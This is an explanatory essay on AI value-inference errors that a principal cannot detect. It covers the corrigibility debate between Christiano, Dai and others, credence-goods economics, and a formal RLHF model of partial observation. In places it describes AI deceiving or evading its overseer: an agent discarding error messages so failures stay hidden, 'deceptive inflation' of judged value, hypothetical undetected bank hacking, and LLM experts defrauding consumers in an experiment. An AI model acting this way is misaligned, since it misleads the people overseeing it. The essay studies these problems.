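# Value-Inference Errors That a Human Principal Cannot Detect

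## What an undetectable value-inference error is

A value-inference error is a mistake by an artificial intelligence (AI) system about what its principal, the person it acts for, wants or would want if well informed. The subject is part of AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Much of that field concerns systems that pursue their own aims, whereas an AI that makes a value-inference error is sincerely trying to serve its principal. It would change course if the principal objected, but the principal cannot detect some of these errors and so has no reason to object.

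The owner of a kitchenware shop, for example, lets an AI assistant choose her suppliers and asks it to keep the shelves full and the costs down. She sees the invoices, the stockroom and the monthly accounts.

Suppose a shop owner's AI assistant moves her orders for bowls from a potter in the next town to a cheaper wholesaler. The shop was the potter's largest customer, so he closes his workshop. The owner would gladly have paid the difference, but she never mentioned the potter, and her invoices do not show that he closed. The closure is a side effect, a change the AI causes to something its instructions did not mention, and she was not watching for it.

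Or suppose the assistant picks frying pans with a cheap coating because it guesses that she cares more about this year's margin than about customers coming back. The coating starts to peel after two years, and by then the shop has sold six hundred pans.

For glassware, the assistant sends her a shortlist of three suppliers. It leaves out a cooperative that charges slightly more but allows ninety days to pay, because it assumes she buys on price. She would have chosen the cooperative for the ninety days. She picks one of the three, the glasses are good, and she is content. Her loss is an opportunity cost, the value forgone when an AI picks an acceptable option although a better one was available.

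The assistant makes a different mistake on her tax return. It buys through a foreign distributor and claims a relief that lowers her bill, because it assumes she wants to pay the least that anyone could argue for. She would rather pay more and never have to think about an audit. She can't see the mistake because a smaller bill looks the same to her whether the claim behind it is cautious or aggressive.

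Finally, the assistant overestimates how much she values speed and pays $20 extra for express delivery on every order. Her orders cost several hundred dollars each and prices change every week, so no single invoice looks wrong.

All five errors are undetected, meaning that the principal does not notice them in time to correct them, whether or not anyone else could. The potter knows exactly what happened to him, and an accountant would probably find the tax claim in an afternoon. Whether an error is "undetectable" therefore depends on the particular person, including her training and the time she has to check.

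### Trying to do what someone wants

The error in the example can occur even if the assistant is well motivated. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021).

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with a person, H, when A is trying to do what H wants. Philosophers of language distinguish two readings of such a phrase. Read *de dicto* ("about what is said"), it means that A aims at whatever H wants, whatever that turns out to be. Read *de re* ("about the thing"), it means that H wants some particular thing and A is trying to bring about that thing. In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The *de re* reading is false because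 A is not trying to get oranges. The *de dicto* reading is true, and Christiano intends that reading, so he counts A as aligned.

He accepts that an aligned AI "can make errors, including moral or psychological errors", and his definition requires fixing them only where that is needed to get the AI to try to do what H wants. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or notice the side effect but not know H well enough to recognise it as bad. On his account, learning more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but prefers the narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent. Intent alignment by itself therefore doesn't limit how many value-inference errors an AI makes or how large they are.

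Calling something a mistake about what the owner wants also requires a standard for what she wants, a phrase Christiano regards as "even more problematic" than "trying". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several standards that people often confuse. An AI could follow the owner's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective interests, or moral values. Whether the assistant made a mistake about the bowls depends on which standard we use. Judged by her instructions, it did well, since costs fell. She had formed no intention about the potter. Her past behaviour even supports the assistant's guess, since she had bought on price for years. Gabriel explains that such evidence is weak because many different sets of goals would make the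 same behaviour optimal, and behaviour carries reliable information only about choices that people actually face. She had never had to choose between a lower price and a neighbour's livelihood.

The switch is clearly a mistake only by the standard of informed preferences, which is why the definition of a value-inference error includes what the principal would want if well informed. Gabriel points out that this standard corrects observable preferences, so observation alone cannot settle what it requires, and that a fully informed person may still want things that harm herself or others. Errors by this standard can also be harder for the owner to detect. She can notice that the assistant missed what she had in mind by comparing the result with her intention, but she may approve a result that misses what she would want if informed, because she lacks the information that would make her object.

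### Errors of skill, and deception

An assistant makes a value-inference error when it is wrong about what matters to its principal. It may still have every fact right, carry out its plan perfectly and hide nothing from her. If it knows she needs pans by Friday but miscounts the delivery days, it has made an error of skill instead. If it drops the potter and leaves this out of its report because it knows she would object, it has deceived her.

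The best-known industry taxonomy instead classifies errors by what the AI knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake as an AI causing such harm unknowingly. For example, an agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The paper defines knowing very broadly, to include any reason for an output that is present in the model or its training, even a bias that the model could not put into words. It excludes reasons that are present only in the AI's surroundings, such as when an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

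A value-inference error can be either a mistake or misalignment. If the assistant had no way to learn that the potter mattered, it made a mistake. If its training had taught it to overrate price for every customer, the cause lies inside the model, and Shah and colleagues would call the error misalignment. The assistant could still be aligned in Christiano's sense, because it sincerely believed it was helping.

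Their remedy for misalignment, informed oversight, is for the overseer (whoever checks the AI's work) to know everything the AI knew when it produced an output. An overseer could ask for the main side effects of a plan, and an honest AI would list them. This does not help with harms the AI itself did not foresee, such as the destructive properties of a new compound. It is more promising for value-inference errors because the assistant often knows the relevant fact, in this case that the potter lost his largest order. But the assistant also knows thousands of other things about her suppliers, and it chooses which to mention using the same wrong picture of her that led it to drop the potter.

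Shah and colleagues do not treat mistakes as a priority. They consider it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself would cause severe harm, because safety engineering and testing already limit the risk from human mistakes, and more capable systems should make fewer mistakes. But by severe harm they mean an incident that significantly harms humanity, which excludes a fatal self-driving car crash. Their judgement is therefore compatible with many losses like the shop owner's. One of the safeguards they rely on is deploying in stages and fixing issues as people identify them, which cannot fix issues that nobody identifies.

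### The correction loop

The usual reassurance about honest errors is that the owner will notice when the assistant does something wrong and say so, and the assistant will then change. Developers correct whole systems in much the same way. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay critical of this reassurance, describes engineers who test to find problems, then understand them, then design fixes.

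Corrigibility makes an AI a good partner in this loop. A corrigible AI keeps its principal informed and in control, and accepts correction. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) wants AI systems that help him correct his mistakes and "avoid unpleasant surprises". He argues that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible. In a postscript, he answers a warning from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI which seems corrigible while it is weak might behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent.

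Corrigibility bears most directly on the end of the loop. A perfectly corrigible assistant would stop using express delivery as soon as the owner complained, but she has no complaint to make. The assistant can help her notice the error by reporting what it did and asking before it acts. Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is to the person, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. He grants that it may misjudge this and stay silent when it should have asked. For example, an assistant that is confident its owner buys on price has no reason to ask her about the cooperative.

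A short calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Let an error cost *c* on every decision, and let the owner notice it with probability *d* each time, independently of the times before. Suppose that once she notices, the error stops. She pays *c* on the first decision for certain, on the second with probability 1 − *d*, on the third with probability (1 − *d*)², and so on:

expected loss = *c* × [1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + …] = *c*/*d*

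If the owner has an even chance of spotting the $20 for express delivery on each order (*d* = 0.5), she loses $40 on average before it stops. At *d* = 0.01, she loses $2,000 on average. At *d* = 0, she never spots it and loses another $20 with every order for as long as the shop trades.

The later steps of the loop only multiply *d* in the formula. If the owner gets the assistant to change with probability *r* each time she notices the error, and otherwise has to notice it again, the expected loss becomes *c*/(*dr*). At *d* = 0.01, an assistant that always accepts correction (*r* = 1) costs her $2,000 on average, and one that accepts it half the time costs her $4,000. At *d* = 0, she never notices the error, so both assistants cost her the same.

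Small errors can also cost more than large ones if they are harder to notice. A repeated $200 error that she has a 1 in 2 chance of catching each time costs $400 on average by the time she catches it. If the error is only $2 but her chance of catching it is 1 in 2,000, the average is $4,000.

The chance *d* differs from the detection rate, which is the share of errors that the principal notices in time. The detection rate depends on what counts as "in time". If *d* = 0.01 and the limit is fifty orders, the owner notices about 40% of such errors.

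The constant *d* is a simplification. It fits the delivery charge fairly well but fits the frying pans badly, because *d* is zero until the coating peels and high afterwards. If an error loses $20 per order, gives no sign for 200 orders, and then has an even chance of discovery on each order, the expected loss is $4,040. All but $40 of that comes from the first 200 orders, when even a vigilant principal could not have detected the error. The formula also leaves out the way one loss can add to the next over a long run of decisions.

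Greater AI capability affects the total in two opposing ways. Shah and colleagues expect it to reduce mistakes, which is plausible. They also hold that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and becomes more so the further the AI exceeds the overseer at the task at hand. That would lower *d*. If an assistant makes a tenth as many errors, but each is a hundredth as likely to be noticed, the expected total is ten times as large. This arithmetic doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice.

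### Before purchase, after use, or never

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality, and errors can be classified the same way. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) attributes this difficulty to the seller's expertise, because the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note in a review that this advantage often remains after the purchase.

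A wrong quantity on a draft order is a search error, and the owner can strike it out before anything ships. The frying pans are an experience error with a long delay. The tax claim is a credence error, unless an audit exposes it. The other cases fit less neatly. The owner could have judged the cooperative's terms at a glance before buying, but the assistant didn't show them to her, so a search quality became something she would never see. She could have called the potter any day. The delivery charge is printed on every invoice, but working out whether speed was worth $20 on a given order would take more than $20 worth of her time.

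Car repair illustrates why doing too much tends to be harder to detect than doing too little. A customer whose car still does not run knows that the repair was insufficient. If the car runs, Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe, he cannot tell whether he got the right repair or a needlessly large one. They cite the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the boot as proof of the replacement. But a customer without technical knowledge cannot tell from the part whether it needed replacing. Similarly, a log of an AI assistant's actions records that the assistant switched suppliers but not whether the owner would have wanted the switch.

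The class of a good also depends on the buyer. A treatment that is a credence good for one patient may not be one for a patient with medical training. A task can likewise change from an experience good to a credence good for the same person when the AI's work becomes too advanced for her to follow.

The parallel is limited because the economics of credence goods is mostly about fraud, and many of its safeguards work by changing incentives. Separating doctors from pharmacies, for instance, removes the profit from prescribing too much. A sincere assistant has the expert's advantage in knowledge but no motive to exploit it, so warranties and second opinions carry over better than rules that remove the profit from fraud.

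### Studying errors that the principal misses

A principal doesn't complain about an error she hasn't detected, so counting such errors requires someone who knows more than she does. The kinds of evidence differ in who that person is and how they learn what the principal doesn't know.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss study in which an ordinary person was one third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Finding this difference required a comparison with people who could judge the advice; no patient could have found it by examining his own operation. The figure does not show which operations were unnecessary, and physicians' families may differ from other people in health or in their preference for surgery.

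An experimenter can get around this by fixing the right answer in advance. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, built a market in which each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability and does not know which. An expert, either a person or a large language model (the kind of AI behind current chatbots), learns which problem it is and chooses a treatment. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 units and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer either way, so that benefit does not reveal whether an expensive treatment was needed. Erlei knows every consumer's problem and can count the unneeded treatments exactly. Unless he wrote concern for others into the language models' objectives, they consistently tried to defraud consumers. A study of an honest adviser could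 still use this design, in which the researcher knows the right answer and the consumer does not.

Formal models can represent these errors directly, because the modeller specifies both the true value of an outcome (how good it is by the principal's own standards, with everything relevant known) and its judged value (how good it looks to her, given what she can see and understand). Field studies compare what people received with how satisfied they were. Records kept over time can reveal harms that appear late. User reports are the weakest evidence, since they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Philosophical argument does not measure these errors, but it can show which assumptions any reassurance about them needs.

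To classify the switch of potters as an error, a researcher must know more about the facts and also know that the owner would have paid to keep the original potter. Experiments usually avoid having to find out what people want by assigning the goal, as Erlei did by paying consumers for solved problems. This makes it possible to count errors exactly, but it only tests whether people notice bad outcomes when everyone already agrees on what they want.

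Sometimes no human can tell what the right answer is. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Researchers can simulate this by using an overseer who knows less than they do, but they must then argue that the result also holds for AI more capable than they are. Waiting until the principal is better informed does not always help either. In his interview with Filan, Christiano worried that a society which develops its values under the influence of AI might go down a bad path and find that "you're sort of by construction now happy with where you are". He was talking about whole civilisations, but the same could happen to the shop owner. After three years of the assistant's choices, she might think of her shop as a place for bargain cookware, and if someone then told her about the potter, she might say that the assistant had been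 right.

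## The argument over whether good intentions and correction are enough

An honest assistant may misread its owner, but in *Corrigibility* Christiano argues that the misreading should shrink over time. He compares the path from one generation of AI to the next to walking either a balance beam, where the smallest error about what people want ends in a fall, or the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes push the walker back towards the middle. He thinks the ravine describes corrigible AI, and that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place.

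### Christiano's argument, step by step

The argument concerns an AI that acts on what its principal wants now, including whether she wants it to stop, rather than on a theory of what would be good for her in the long run. The argument has four steps.

1. A rough model of a person is enough to predict that she wants her AI to turn off when she presses the off button, and that she does not want it to lie to her. She need not notice any error for this to be true.
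2. An AI that acts on these wishes will keep her informed and let her correct it. This also holds whether or not she notices anything.
3. An AI that knows her preferences only approximately still knows that she would prefer the approximation to get better. It will try to learn more about her, and if it builds another AI, it will try to give that AI her preferences and not its own current guess. This takes only the AI's own wish to learn.
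4. The AI removes errors faster than it makes new ones, so a wide range of starting errors leads to an acceptable outcome. For this it needs information as well as the wish to learn. Either the principal notices an error and tells it, or it finds the error on its own.

Christiano does not state the last step separately, but without it the AI would want to improve but would not actually do so. The shop owner's assistant can sincerely want to understand her better and still not ask about the potter, just as it did not ask about the cooperative.

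Suppose the assistant's errors cost her $100 a week, of which $80 comes from errors she can notice and $20 from errors that neither of them has any reason to suspect. If correction halves the noticeable part every month, that part costs 8 cents a week after ten months, and the total is $20.08. The errors she can notice have almost vanished, so she would reasonably conclude that the assistant now understands her. In terms of the valley, the ground slopes steeply in the directions she can see and is flat in the others.

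There are good arguments for the claim that a rough model is enough. Christiano imagines an AI that chooses actions by predicting how happy its overseer would be with each one. He argues that if it is considering an action because the action would mislead her, it can easily predict that she would object, and a smarter AI should predict her even better. He also explains why the AI must care about correction directly. If it accepted correction only because this served long-term values it thought it shared with her, a slight difference between its values and hers would turn them into adversaries.

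He admits that the argument mostly covers situations like those in the AI's training, and calls it "not at all formal". He also writes that if people are on average unhappy with how corrigible such an AI is, then by construction it has misread their wishes. But if people are happy with the AI, that does not show it has read them correctly, because they may never have noticed a misreading.

### The bank

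In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that an AI trained as Christiano proposed would have even a good enough rough model. Under that proposal, a human overseer would answer only small, simple questions, which give less opportunity to corrupt her judgement, and the AI would combine many such answers to handle a large task. Dai compared helping someone to translating. A fluent translator knows far more than she can explain, and she can use that knowledge only on whole sentences in context. Helping someone may likewise depend on a feel for what people want that the helper cannot put into words. An AI that learned from fragments would take requests too literally and misinterpret them "without realizing it".

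In the discussion below the essay, Dai imagined asking his AI to make him some money. The AI "undetectably hacks into" his bank, not knowing that this is against his morals. Dai asked whether this violates corrigibility.

Christiano answered that it is not. It would be one if the AI had hidden the break-in because it knew he would otherwise have corrected it, or if it had cut back its usual ways of informing people. An AI would have to take such steps actively, so he thinks developers can much more plausibly prevent them. He called the break-in a failure of competence that "we can probably avoid" and that is "still not nearly severe enough to kick you out of the basin of attraction".

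The bank is an easy case for Christiano, because almost everybody objects to bank robbery and even a crude model of the user would include that objection. In the same reply he granted that nobody can avoid mistakes of this kind in general. The potter is a harder case, since plenty of shop owners would have made the switch themselves. Christiano's distinction between hiding something and failing to mention it matters more to the developer than to the user, because it helps the developer see what to fix, while the user's bank statement looks the same in both cases.

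Later in the discussion, Christiano suggested that to stay correctable, an AI should ask what to do given that V, its estimate of the user's values, is only its best guess, rather than asking "What behavior is best according to values {V}?" An AI that reasons this way has a reason to check with the user, because the answer might change what it does. Decision theorists call this benefit value of information. Similarly, an AI that makes toast should work out the drawbacks of each method as it works out the method itself, rather than simply look for the fastest one. This helps wherever the AI can tell that its guess is shaky, but it would not have helped the potter, because the assistant was confident in its guess.

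Another participant, zhukeepa, made a similar argument. A corrigible AI has to check with its principal before it does anything important, so it has to recognise what she would consider important, and zhukeepa doubted that an AI with a very different mind could learn this. Christiano disagreed. He said that an AI might fail to recognise a decision as morally important, decide wrongly and destroy a great deal of value, but he would not call that incorrigible. His example was "mindcrime", which means mistreating conscious beings that exist only inside a computation. When Dai asked whether this would at least be a failure of alignment, Christiano said no, because the AI is trying to do what people want but makes a moral error. He also accepted that an AI could kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what they want.

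This is consistent with his definition of alignment, but it means an AI can be perfectly corrigible and still do enormous harm that nobody corrects. Christiano's optimism therefore depends on his other claim, that errors like the break-in leave the AI inside the basin.

### When an unnoticed error stays harmless

Suppose the user learns about the bank a year later. He still disapproves of theft, the bank still has its records, and the assistant is still willing to be corrected. He tells it to stop, and it helps him pay the money back. Christiano is right that this error leaves the correction loop intact. The potter's workshop may not reopen, but the shop owner can still tell her assistant to ask about local suppliers next time. Being inside the basin means that later correction will work, even if the loss so far was large.

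An error does more damage if it concerns correction itself. Suppose the assistant decides that the owner finds long reports tedious, and shortens them. Even if it is right about the tedium, she now finds fewer of its other errors, including any mistake about how much she wants to be told. Christiano assumes that even a rough model gets this wish right. It probably does capture that she wants to be informed, but whether she would want to hear about the potter in particular is a much finer judgement.

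The assistant may also learn the wrong lesson from her silence. Say it is 90% sure that she approves of how it picks suppliers, and believes that if she disapproved, she would complain in any given month with probability one half. After five months without a complaint, Bayes' rule puts its confidence at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.997

The assistant is now 99.7% sure and has even less reason to ask. But its user cannot see how it picks suppliers, so she would have kept quiet whether it was right or wrong, and it should still be only 90% sure. An assistant that kept track of what she can see would not count her silence as evidence that it was right.

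The errors most likely to escape the basin are those that change the principal, as when the shop owner comes to prefer bargain cookware and no longer objects to losing the potter. Another thought experiment by zhukeepa gives a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent messiah is sincerely trying to help his followers. They know this and take his advice, and eventually they settle into a life of artificial bliss. If they had reflected first, they might have decided to do something about animal suffering, but they never got around to it, and now nobody is left who would raise the issue.

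One respondent objected that the point of corrigibility is to keep people in control. A corrigible messiah who began poisoning his followers would stop when they told him to, and if he believed he was doing good, he would have no reason to hide it. An AI only slightly more intelligent than people, which accepted correction and explained its plans well, would put them in a pretty good position, though they would have to rely on their own wisdom rather than the AI's. zhukeepa accepted much of this and agreed that a corrigible superintelligence would probably improve people's lives and avoid killing them, but still expected people to miss most of the good they could have achieved. zhukeepa also found it hard to imagine an AI that understood people well enough to be corrigible, and surpassed them at engineering or strategy, without also being able to talk them into almost anything.

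Christiano asked why people with far more time to think, and with enhanced intelligence, would decide worse than people would today. He added that the same thing could happen to a civilisation that never built AI, so it has little to do with alignment. He allowed that AI might speed up other kinds of progress more than it speeds up deliberation, but considered that a separate problem. Dai wondered whether it was separate, since a method of aligning AI might make some kinds of progress easier than others.

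The respondent's answer works well for the poisoning, because followers who see others die have something to object to. It works less well for the bliss, because the messiah could explain every step truthfully and the followers could approve each one. Christiano's question has force only if the followers spend their extra time reconsidering how they live, and people who are content have less reason to do that.

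### Options the principal has no concept of

The messiah's followers could at least have understood what they were neglecting, but in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a principal who could not. No human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he puts humans in place of the AI and ants in place of its principals. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes that someone could make humans do this, and asks whether the ants would be well served.

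In one memoir, the humans may inform the ants but not act. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans may act on their own theories as long as the ants could recognise each action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. These rules keep the humans from doing anything the ants could not follow, but also deprive the ants of most of the help the humans could have given, and the ants do not know that such help existed. The shop owner lost a supplier's credit terms in much the same way, except that someone could have explained the terms to her in a minute.

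Giving the humans more freedom allows other errors. In one memoir, they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of spearing them. These humans are not well-meaning in the relevant sense, because they are acting on a badly chosen reward. The last memoir describes well-meaning humans who have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the council has decided that the ants would probably like a few ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

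The Council meets every requirement of Christiano's third step. It knows that its model is imperfect and works hard to improve it, but it long ago gave up asking the ants such questions. Conitzer doubts that these questions have answers, because an ant that could understand the options would have to be a different kind of creature. If he is right, the Council has no definite answer to converge on, however much it wants to learn.

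The ant analogy assumes that AI will be far more intelligent than people, and Conitzer discusses cases where the analogy would not apply. AI might end up only somewhat more intelligent than the most capable people, who could then still weigh in on decisions with enough effort and help. He is not confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp. He finds it more realistic that AI will vastly exceed people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its understanding of the world remains inferior in others. The analogy fits such systems poorly. Unlike ants, people can also ask follow-up questions, which may reveal that they lack a concept, although asking won't supply it.

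### The dispute since 2025

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai returned to the metaphor and asked whether human values might have a basin too. One response was that any such basin may be wide in some directions and very thin in others, which would make its average width a poor guide to safety. More recent argument has been about engineering. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen treats the basin as shorthand for the engineers' cycle of testing and fixing. Corrigibility matters on this view because an AI without it would generally have an incentive to interfere with that cycle, but even with a corrigible AI, the engineers still have to find the problems.

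John Wentworth had already argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people can probably fix problems, or at least avoid making them worse, "so long as we can see the problems". Max Harms, who advocates building AI whose single goal is corrigibility, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he described corrigibility as robustly keeping "their human principal driving the situation". Harms thinks careful iteration towards a fully corrigible AI would probably fail, while Wentworth is sure it would.

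Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, whose copies work together like a thousand brilliant people thinking at high speed. Yunna reasons in readable language, and specialists study its internal workings. A varied group of people has checked every training example three times, but mistakes remain, so Yunna's idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong. Some of the failures Harms considers need no bad intent. Yunna might like explaining how corrigible it is without realising that it is manipulating its listeners. Training it to help with philosophy might also make it more persuasive, and it could then lead people towards its flawed idea of corrigibility.

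Harms guesses that a sudden jump in capability has a 25% chance of causing disaster, that deception or hidden problems have a 50% chance, and that confusion about what people want or how to measure it has a 70% chance. Treating these risks as independent, he puts the chance of success at 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He calls this thinking out loud, and the numbers aren't based on data, but they show that he considers confusion the greatest danger. Without that risk, his other two figures would give a 37.5% chance of success.

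He still has some hope that the confusion can be dealt with. People could pass the AI's philosophical writing through several paraphrasers to strip out any persuasive wording, then have a sceptical council read the result. More generally, he compares testing an AI with testing a pupil who may or may not understand algebra. The pupil could be cheating or relying on tricks, but each harder test the pupil passes is some evidence of understanding.

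Wentworth answered in the comments that training rewards an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for problems, which may be easier than actually searching. He thinks people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement. That seems too strong as a general rule, since it would also exclude most school exams. He does allow that markets can correct hidden faults if enough customers can recognise them. A few knowledgeable cooks, for example, can warn everyone else about a bad frying pan. But other customers can't tell that an assistant has misread one shop owner, because they don't know what she wants either.

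Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) does not assume that the AI is well-meaning. It examines the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and that the world these AIs would most prefer would be almost worthless to humans. Carlsmith thinks such AIs might still behave reliably enough, even outside the situations they were trained on. But he considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on them to turn down opportunities for power once they are smarter than people, and wants any such reliance to be brief. A sincere AI raises a related worry, because it may share most human concerns but weigh a few of them in a way no person would. Its principal could miss the resulting errors while looking for the kinds of mistake a human assistant makes.

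By 2026, some critics were arguing that developers should not aim for corrigibility at all, because a corrigible AI carries out the wishes of whoever controls it, even mistaken or cruel ones. They added that such deference is so unlike ordinary human character that training for it might make an AI less human in other, unpredictable ways. Defenders replied that corrigibility is mainly for prototypes. Suppose a faulty AI believes that shutting it down will cause a plague of giant moon frogs. Its engineers would want to see that belief and have the AI shut down anyway. This is a good case for corrigibility because any engineer can tell that the belief is false.

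### Where the two sides make different predictions

Much of the dispute is about whether more capable AI is better at recognizing what it doesn't know about a person. Christiano expects a more intelligent AI to predict its overseer better, and he is probably right about the average prediction. Dai's objection concerns the cases where the AI is wrong and doesn't suspect it. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether more capable systems ask about the decisions they would otherwise get wrong, as well as whether they get fewer wrong.

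They also disagree about whether undetected errors weaken the correction loop. If most resemble the break-in, they do some harm but don't affect later correction. If many of them shorten reports or turn silence into false confidence, each one makes the next harder to catch. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the same person and AI long enough to see whether the detection rate falls, because counting errors would not distinguish the two cases.

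Harms's council and the respondent's well-explained plans both depend on people with good help being able to judge work they could not have produced. Wentworth expects people to approve whatever looks right, and the ants in Conitzer's analogy can't judge the work at all. Each position may be correct for a different gap between human and AI capability, so experiments need to vary that gap to find out where human judgement stops being useful.

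The messiah example raises the question of whether someone who has relied on an AI for years would still object to the things she would have objected to at the start. This is a question about people more than about AI. Christiano expects people to make better decisions with more time and knowledge, while zhukeepa fears that an AI could corrupt their judgement without anyone intending it. Researchers can test this only if they record what people care about before they start relying on the AI.

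## Formal models of learning from a principal who sees only part of the outcome

The shop owner's silence misled her assistant because she could not see how it picked suppliers. Her praise can mislead it in the same way. If she rates each week's work by the invoices and the stockroom, her ratings reflect only what she can see there. An assistant that treats those ratings as a full account of what she wants will learn to make its work look good to her.

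Most chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers a scoring rule that would explain their choices, and further training steers the model towards outputs that score highly. Earlier mathematical work assumed that the people comparing outputs see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when they see only part of it.

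### Judged value and true value

Let *s* be everything that happens in one run of a task. Its true value, *G*(*s*), adds up how much the principal values each state in the run, including states she doesn't know about. The AI sees all of *s*, but the principal sees only an observation, *o* = *O*(*s*), such as a log file.

Different runs can produce the same log, so she has to guess what happened. Write *B*(*s* | *o*) for the probability she gives to run *s* after seeing log *o*. The value she expects from the log is

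*V*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*), summed over all runs *s*

The judged value of a run, *Ĝ*(*s*), is the value she expects from its log, *V*(*O*(*s*)).

A policy, π, is a rule by which the AI chooses its actions. Luck also affects how a run turns out, so the model compares policies by their averages:

*Ĵ*(π) = average of *Ĝ*(*s*) over the runs that π produces

*J*(π) = average of *G*(*s*) over the same runs

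The principal wants a high *J*, but RLHF maximises *Ĵ*. In the model, she compares logs *o* and *o*′ and prefers *o* with probability

σ(β × [*V*(*o*) − *V*(*o*′)]), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

She usually picks the log that she thinks is better, and the positive number β sets how reliably she does so. The algorithm treats her choices as if she had seen the runs themselves, and fits a scoring rule *F* so that σ(β × [*F*(*s*) − *F*(*s*′)]) matches them. Because σ is strictly increasing, *F* matches her choices only if *F*(*s*) − *F*(*s*′) equals *Ĝ*(*s*) − *Ĝ*(*s*′) for every pair of runs. *F* therefore equals the judged value *Ĝ* plus a constant, which doesn't affect how policies are ranked. With enough comparisons, RLHF gives the top rank to the policy with the highest *Ĵ*.

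The value-inference error occurs when the AI concludes that the principal values whatever leads to a good log, before acting on that conclusion. She can't expose the mistake by checking the conclusion against her own ratings, because it fits all of them.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The principal overestimates a run when its judged value is higher than its true value, and underestimates it when the judged value is lower. Let *E*⁺(π) be her average overestimate under a policy π, counting every other run as zero, and let *E*⁻(π) be her average underestimate, computed the same way. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways π can go wrong compared with a reference policy ρ.

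π shows deceptive inflation relative to ρ if *E*⁺(π) > *E*⁺(ρ) and *Ĵ*(π) > *Ĵ*(ρ). This means the principal overestimates the AI's work more, and the work looks better to her, under π than under ρ.

Overjustification means that *E*⁻(π) < *E*⁻(ρ) and *J*(π) < *J*(ρ). The human underestimates the AI's work less under π than under ρ, but the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, instead of covering it in fifteen minutes and using the rest to discuss what to do next, the adviser is better informed but the project is worse off.

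The main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy with the highest true value, and let π̂ be a policy with the highest judged value. If neither policy maximizes both values, then π̂ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any policy,

*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π) = *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π)

because the gap between judged and true value is whatever she overestimates minus whatever she underestimates. Compared with π*, the policy π̂ has a higher judged value and a lower true value, so its gap is larger. Either *E*⁺ is higher, which together with the higher judged value makes deceptive inflation, or *E*⁻ is lower, which together with the lower true value makes overjustification.

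This shows which forms the error can take but not how large the error is, and it follows with little extra argument from the earlier result that RLHF maximises judged value. That earlier result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains the model on people's choices without building a separate scoring rule.

### Installing software

Lang and colleagues apply the model to an AI agent that installs software while its user reads the log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics card, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a failure whose error message is discarded subtracts a further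 *r*.

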